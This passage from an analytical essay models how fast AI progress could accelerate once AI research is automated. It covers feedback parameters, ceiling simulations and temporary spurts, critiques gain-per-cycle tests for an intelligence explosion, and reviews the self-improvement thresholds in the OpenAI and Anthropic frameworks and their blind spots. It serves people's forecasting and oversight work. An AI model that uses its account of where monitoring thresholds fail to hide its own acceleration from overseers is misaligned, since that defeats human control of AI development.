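| 2 years | 1.8 times | 7.4 | 3,400 times |
| 3.8 years | the same | 9.8 | 46,000 times |

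The first year brings about five years' worth of progress. The pace falls back to its pre-automation level once efficiency has risen by a factor of 10^(1/0.214), or about 46,000. This takes 3.8 years, compared with 9.8 years at the old pace. Progress then becomes slower than it was before automation, but a rival that kept to the old pace, tripling its efficiency every year, would need more than 15 years from the start to catch up.

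The calculation holds the stock of chips, λ and r fixed. If the stock instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to late 2026, the pace would settle at about twice its old level and never return to it. The calculation also assumes that every improvement helps with research at once and that researchers never have to wait for experiments. Both assumptions make the burst look faster than it would be.

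### How long a tenfold acceleration takes

Chan and colleagues work through a case with r above one. They use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three areas.

Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the rate is ten times its initial value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take 17 months if the initial doubling time is 4.5 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

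The calculation assumes that r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck emerges, and it ignores limits on compute and data. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r also extends below one.

The 17-month estimate depends on λ as well as r, and a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ is at most one in the standard model. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, a tenfold acceleration would take about 37 months.

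On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, as if full automation brought no immediate speed-up. If automation immediately made progress eight times as fast, the pace would need to rise only another 25% to reach ten times today's. Even with λ at 0.6, that would take about a month.

### Simulations with a ceiling

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 simulations for Forethought include an initial jump and a ceiling. Each starts when AI systems take over all of a company's AI research, and keeps the stock of chips fixed. The results depend mainly on the size of the jump, on r, and on how far software can still improve.

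To estimate how much full automation would speed up software progress, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour. They drew on interviews with five AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* The researchers guessed that full automation would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so with chips fixed they read this as a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up, and a simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because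 weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

For r, they used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

They estimated the distance to the ceiling in two steps. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They allowed a range of 100 to 1 million times for this gain. Then they listed ways software might learn more efficiently than a brain, such as studying more and better data or escaping the physical constraints on neurons. They guessed a factor for each and settled on a further efficiency gain of 10^4 to 10^10 times.

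In total, software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient. Effective compute, which combines chips and efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress stops accelerating. With a ceiling 11 years' worth of progress away, this happens after less than two years' worth, and the pace never rises more than about 30% above its level just after automation. At the central values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump at automation.

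Davidson and Houlden drew each input at random from its range and counted how often the simulations fit a given amount of progress into a short time.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in the recent past and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. At three times the recent pace, one year would bring about as much progress as the three years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or the roughly three years between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 model.

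They also simulated a more gradual transition, in which the speed-up builds over five years. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year was still about 60%, and the chance of ten years' progress rose to about 30%. They think the increase probably comes from using more generous values for r and the distance to the ceiling in this version.

### How much the guesses matter

The inputs to these simulations are largely guesses. Drawing them at random shows what the guesses imply but adds no evidence. Davidson and Houlden largely agree, warning of "garbage in, garbage out" and saying that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

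The conclusion about thirtyfold progress depends most on the assumed ceiling. The highest ceiling in the simulations leaves room for only 16 years' worth of progress, so no simulation could have produced 30 years' worth, however fast it ran. The ceiling is also the input with the least evidence behind it. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might be worth a factor of 3 to 30, and nothing in their argument rules out 300 or 3 million. The high ends of their individual guesses multiply to about 10^14. They lowered this to 10^10, partly because 10^14 seemed extremely high and partly because some of the gains might overlap.

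The threefold result is more reliable. Even the lowest ceiling allows six years' worth of progress, so this result depends mostly on the initial jump and r, for which there is at least some evidence.

Past progress gives some reason to doubt the higher ceilings. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, while even the lowest ceiling in the simulations assumes a further gain of 10^6. But the two numbers measure different things. The first is how much less training time it takes to match a small, old model, which may leave limited room for savings. The second, Davidson and Houlden's ceiling, is how much better a system could become with the same computing power.

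### What could stop progress earlier

An explosion may stop far below the physical limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that even an optimal neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence achievable with the same computing power, and an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. AI systems that excelled at improving neural networks could therefore exhaust that approach and stall. *From AGI to ASI* counts a ceiling on today's combination of pretraining, post-training and scaffolding among the most plausible obstacles, and suggests that further progress might then require a sharply different approach. Explosions could end at very different levels, depending on where they started and whether the AI systems found a new approach.

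A fixed stock of chips could impose a ceiling of its own. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If training compute (T) is 100 and algorithm quality (A) is 20, capability is 2,000. Better algorithms can raise it to 10,000, but once A reaches 100, further improvements add nothing. Doubling T to 200 would raise this limit to 40,000. Gundlach and colleagues found that past inventions helped most in large training runs, and the formula exaggerates that pattern. If something like the formula holds, a software explosion would stall early and could resume only as new chips arrived.

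Training data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the internet will probably not provide new data fast enough after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of AI progress. AI systems can make some of their own training data in fields where a computer can check their answers, but progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at writing software long after their progress in other fields has levelled off.

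Other limits would cap the pace of progress but not its final level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what happens if AI labour grows without limit while the computing power for research stays fixed. In its example, the elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.83. If both have equal weight, no amount of extra labour can make progress more than 32 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's simulations have no such cap because they set the elasticity to one. Ord notes that a cap on the percentage growth rate turns explosive growth into fast exponential growth, as a minimum cycle length can.

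### Temporary spurts

Acceleration can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think one is likely, since AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, one using 10 units of computing power and the other 90. AI systems make the larger process ten times as efficient each year but cannot improve the smaller one.

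| Year | Smaller process | Larger process | Total | Overall gain in efficiency that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.3-fold |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 10 | 0.09 | 10.09 | 1.08-fold |

The AI systems improve their part of the work just as quickly in the third year as in the first, but by then that part hardly affects the total. Overall efficiency cannot rise more than tenfold unless someone improves the smaller process. If AI systems learned to improve that process too, a new spurt could begin.

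A spurt also ends when the part that AI is improving reaches its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If the kernels already use 50% of the chip's capacity, better ones can at most double the speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster. New model designs are harder to check because a convincing test may require a large training run. A few months of rapidly falling running costs would therefore be weak evidence that an acceleration will last. It would help to know which parts of the work were improving and what share of the total cost they still made up.

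### Why the threshold matters less than the jump

Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion is about whether r is above one, which Tadepalli's simulations don't settle. For the first year or two after full automation, the answer may matter less than the size of the initial jump.

The next table compares the fading process from the start of this section with an accelerating one. Both have a λ of 0.5, a fixed stock of chips and no ceiling. The fading process starts at ten times the old pace, and the accelerating one starts at three times.

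| Time since automation | Tenfold jump, r = 0.7 | Threefold jump, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years' worth | 1.6 years' worth |
| 1 year | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| 3 years | 8.9 | 19.0 |

The accelerating process takes about 20 months to overtake the fading one. After that, r matters a great deal if nothing stops the acceleration. But by the end of the third year, the accelerating process has raised efficiency about a billionfold, well beyond the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling.

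A ceiling further weakens the effect of crossing the threshold. With Davidson and Houlden's central values (an eightfold jump, r = 1.2 and a ceiling 11 years' worth of progress away), a continuous version of their model produces 4.4 years' worth of AI progress in the first year and 6.2 in the first three years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Changed input | Progress after 1 year | Progress after 3 years |
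|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.1 years' worth | 3.6 years' worth |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Ceiling 6 years' worth away | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Ceiling 16 years' worth away | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| r of 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| r of 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 crosses the threshold but increases progress over three years by only about 40%. Moving from the nearest ceiling to the farthest almost doubles three-year progress. Moving from the smallest initial speed-up to the largest also almost doubles it, and multiplies first-year progress by about six.

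These comparisons cover only a small part of r's full range. In the first year, the model produces less than one year's worth of progress if r starts at 0.4, and nearly all of the 11 years' worth below the ceiling if r starts at 3.6. Learning whether r is far from one therefore helps a forecaster much more than learning whether it is 0.9 or 1.1.

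## What do these results mean for criteria based on gain per cycle?

Under a simple test for an intelligence explosion, a process is explosive, or becoming so, only if each cycle gains at least as much as the last. Anyone with scores for a few successive systems can apply this test without knowing dates, budgets or the value of r. Nathan Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement started from a slightly stricter version, in which each new model must bring a bigger improvement than the one before.

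### Chalmers's fixed proportion

The test resembles a premise in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), the best-known philosophical version of Good's argument. Chalmers supposes that the first machine more intelligent than people exceeds its makers by some ratio, δ (delta), and that each machine builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. If δ is 1.1, each generation is at least 10% more intelligent than the last, and the 49th machine is over 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

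The premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption, and says that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. His example is a series of gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which would bring intelligence to a limit about 21% above its starting point.

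The fixed proportion is sufficient for Chalmers's conclusion but not necessary. He argues for superintelligence, not unlimited growth, and suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible standard. He accepts that the premise need only hold for one type of system and for enough generations to get there, but even this is more than his conclusion requires. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a hundredth smaller than the one before (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on). The fixed proportion fails at the second generation and the gains form a convergent series, but the 65th machine still passes 100 times human intelligence.

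Chalmers also says that a limited rise in intelligence and a large rise in speed would together have at least some of the effects of an explosion. In a 2012 reply to commentaries, he describes an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation creates more intelligent systems, and he sets no minimum gain. So the gain-per-cycle test treats his sufficient condition as a necessary one.

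His evidence that gains would not shrink is thin. He points out that Alan Turing was better at design than an average person by a fairly small margin, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of importance. That is one exceptional case, and it doesn't show whether a tenth generation of machines would gain as much as the ninth.

### Two ways to get the wrong answer

The test misses an acceleration when cycles shorten faster than gains shrink. In this invented log, every gain is smaller than the one before.

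| Cycle | Gain | Length in months | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12 | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 7 | 57% |
| 3 | 24% | 4 | 91% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.5 | 140% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.5 | 251% |

The process fails the test at the second cycle and at every cycle after that, while its yearly growth rate rises sixfold.

The opposite error occurs when gains grow only because outside funders pay for more research. In the next log, each cycle takes a year, and investors double their spending every cycle for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

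| Cycle | Gain | Spending | Gain per unit of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 20 points |
| 2 | 24% | 2 | 12 points |
| 3 | 28% | 4 | 7 points |
| 4 | 32% | 8 | 4 points |
| 5 | 36% | 16 | 2.3 points |

This process passes the test every year. Its growth is super-exponential while spending keeps rising, but it does not sustain itself. If spending stayed at 16 and the gain per unit kept falling at about the same rate, the next two cycles would gain roughly 20% and 11%.

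Whether the second log is a false alarm depends on why spending doubled. If investors doubled it because each model was better than the last, the spending is part of the feedback loop, and the log could be a record of an explosion driven by reinvestment. The gains would be identical in both cases, so nobody could distinguish the two using the gains alone.

### One history on two scales

The test also depends on how capability is scored. The same five cycles can pass it on one measure and fail it on another, even if gains on both are calculated as percentages. The second measure in this table is the base-10 logarithm of the first.

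| Cycle | Capability | Gain | Logarithm of capability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 1.30 | 30% |
| 2 | 44 | 120% | 1.64 | 26% |
| 3 | 106 | 140% | 2.02 | 23% |
| 4 | 275 | 160% | 2.44 | 21% |
| 5 | 769 | 180% | 2.89 | 18% |

Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. Intuition may let us rank two systems, but we can seldom use it to judge whether one is 20% or 100% better.

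The choice of ability matters as well as the choice of scale. *Against the singularity hypothesis* says that a claim about accelerating growth must first name the quantity that is growing, and it chooses general intelligence. Chalmers shows that his argument does not require general intelligence. It needs one ability that feeds back into itself, such as programming, and a second ability that we care about and that rises with the first. Gains in scores for the second ability could shrink while the first was exploding, or the scores could level off because the two abilities had stopped rising together.

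Whether growth is singular depends less on these choices. If a quantity grows singularly, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. The same is true of any two measures that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls "similar", meaning that neither can grow without limit unless the other does too.

Measures that are not similar can mislead badly, and Ord warns about METR's time horizon in particular. Suppose a system has a constant 1% chance of failing in each hour of work. Its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing, is then 69 hours. If engineers cut the hourly failure rate by 0.2 percentage points every year, the horizon rises to 87, 116, 173 and 347 hours, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. Its yearly gains grow from 25% to 100% over the first four years, although the failure rate falls by the same amount each year. Over all five years, the system's success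 rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 99% to 100%.

An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's benchmark. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and that other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A longer horizon also doesn't shorten the generation time by itself. Effective compute has a similar weakness, because even unlimited computing power might not help current systems in fields where computers can't check their answers.

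### What the alternatives need

Better criteria require more data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes the newest of them, a reproduction number modelled on the one for epidemics, to test whether improvements amplify from cycle to cycle.

| Criterion | What someone has to measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per cycle | Scores of successive systems | Time and outside spending |
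| Growth rate in calendar time | Scores with dates | Outside spending |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Growth rates at different levels of technology, with people and chips held fixed | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Generation time | When each system starts work on its successor and when the successor takes over | The size of the gains |
| Burtsev's reproduction number | Strength of feedback and how quickly research gets harder | The overall pace of progress |

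The calendar growth rate is the easiest of these to add, and it would have shown the acceleration in the first log. But it would also have flagged the second log, where investment drove the acceleration. A rising rate also doesn't show that growth is singular.

Holding inputs fixed would show how much investors contribute to growth. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if, with outside inputs constant, the growth rate is higher when the technology is more advanced. But no leading company has held its staff and chips constant, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened if one had. Cunningham and colleagues derived their threshold of 15% per index point from such an estimate. The definition also requires deciding which inputs count as outside, because chips do in a software explosion but not in one driven by revenue.

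Generation times would be much easier to collect, because a company knows when its own systems start and finish their work. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report them, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks that a computer can check. The reports would show whether cycles were still getting shorter or had reached a minimum length, which outsiders can't infer from release dates. The reports would also need some measure of the gains, because short cycles that achieve nothing are harmless.

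### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev measures capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks at fixed prices, on a logarithmic scale. An improvement then has two effects on later research. It makes AI systems more useful as researchers, and it uses up some of the easier discoveries. The reproduction number, R, compares the two:

R = (gain in research productivity × share that reaches the next system) ÷ increase in difficulty

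The middle term accounts for benefits that don't reach the next system, for example when nobody has time to review the work of AI researchers or when a promising change fails its tests. If a small improvement makes research 8% more productive, three-quarters of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 5% harder, then R is 0.75 × 8 ÷ 5, or 1.2.

If R is above one, small improvements amplify. When research is fast compared with the length of a cycle and R is 1.2, a lead of one unit over the expected path grows to 1.2 units after one cycle and 1.44 after two. With an R of 0.8, it shrinks to 0.8 and then 0.64. In the standard model with fully automated research, a fixed stock of chips and no losses, R equals r because the feedback is λ and the increase in difficulty is β.

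Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for amplification. It is not sufficient because a bigger budget speeds up progress without changing R. For example, a company that doubles its pace by hiring makes discoveries twice as fast but also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. This result holds in his simplest model. In practice, more chips could raise R by relieving a shortage of experiments, or more research could lower it by overwhelming the people who review the results. Burtsev allows for such effects.

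Meeting such a criterion is not necessary, because amplification can be extremely slow. Suppose R is 1.1, an improvement takes six months to help with further research, and research is getting harder at a continuous rate of 50% a year. By Burtsev's formula, a lead then takes about 18 years to double. Someone watching a benchmark would see nothing unusual for a long time.

More research effort can speed this up, but only to a point. If the delay before an improvement helps with research is τ (tau), the growth rate of a lead can't exceed

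ln R ÷ τ

A lead therefore grows at most R-fold in each delay period. With an R of 1.1 and a six-month delay, the lead takes at least 3.6 years to double, however many researchers the company has. Cutting the delay to one month reduces the minimum to about seven months. The delay has the same role here as the generation time in Ord's theorem, which strengthens the case for reporting the delay.

R describes only current conditions and can change as capability grows. In one of Burtsev's examples, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches a frontier. If R starts at 1.5 and the feedback stays equally strong, R falls below one a third of the way to the frontier. A new approach to AI could also move the frontier, so a low R now doesn't rule out a later explosion.

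R may also be above one for the industry even when it is below one for every company in it. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Their combined R is 1.1, which a regulator who examined each company separately would miss.

Nobody has measured R yet. Burtsev notes that existing tests of AI research ability cover parts of the loop but don't show how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later development. His criterion is closer than gain per cycle to what matters, but for now it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging any company.

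### What the companies use

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses the gain-per-cycle test in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

A model reaches Critical, the framework's highest threshold for self-improvement, if it meets either of two criteria. The first is being a superhuman AI research scientist. The second is causing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A "generation" here is an amount of progress, which a company might achieve in one cycle or in several smaller ones, so the second criterion measures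 speed in calendar time.

OpenAI requires the model to have caused the improvement, but gives no method for subtracting the effect of extra chips or staff. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that the company defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and has no way to compare progress across releases. The essay proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months. An independent body could check this threshold, but two months is about 330 working hours, far longer than any task in the data Tadepalli used. Reaching a fixed level of ability also doesn't show whether progress is accelerating.

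Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also has a criterion that can be met in either of two ways. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of progress doubles compared with the fastest pace the company had sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this pace refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

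The policy illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain. If compute kept tripling, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold that year, which is three times its usual pace. With a λ of 0.6, that would take about six times as much research effort, even before allowing for ideas that get harder to find. From the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year.

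A company could also reach 81-fold without any help from AI, by increasing its compute 27-fold. Anthropic excludes this case by requiring it to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The requirement about automation is the clearest correction for outside inputs in either company's rules, although "plausible" leaves a lot to judgement.

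Both speed thresholds can detect dangerous progress that is not explosive. In the earlier example, where a tenfold speed-up fades because r is 0.7, software progress stays above five times the old pace for about five months and above twice the old pace for about 20 months. A threshold that ignored this much progress because the gains were shrinking would be a poor safety rule.

Anthropic's threshold has already produced disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models,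 not on observations of current ones. It had just said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. A threshold that includes expectations can give earlier warning, but outsiders can't use a log of past cycles to check whether a company has met it.

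### What a finite record can show

No record of past cycles can show whether growth is singular, because the first five or even five hundred terms of an infinite series don't affect whether it converges. For example, the log in which gains fall from 40% to 17% and cycles shorten from a year to six weeks is equally consistent with two very different futures. If each later cycle takes 60% as long as the one before and gains continue at 15%, 13%, 12% and so on, in proportion to 1/(n + 2), growth is singular about 29 months after the start. If the gains instead halve with every cycle after the fifth, capability never reaches four times its starting level.

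Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period cannot show whether an explosion is under way. Slow growth can be followed by much faster growth later.

He still counts such measurements as evidence. An explosion is more likely if a 1% rise in capability has recently raised the speed of improvement by more than 1%, and less likely if the increase was smaller. It also helps to know whether this response has been getting stronger or weaker, and how much further the generation time could fall.

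It is easier to estimate growth over the next year or two than to determine whether it would reach infinity in a finite time. In the same log, the fifth cycle gained 17% in a month and a half. At that pace, the next tenfold rise would take 22 months, and at twice that pace it would take 11. Someone deciding how often to inspect a company can use that range whether or not the growth would eventually have been singular.
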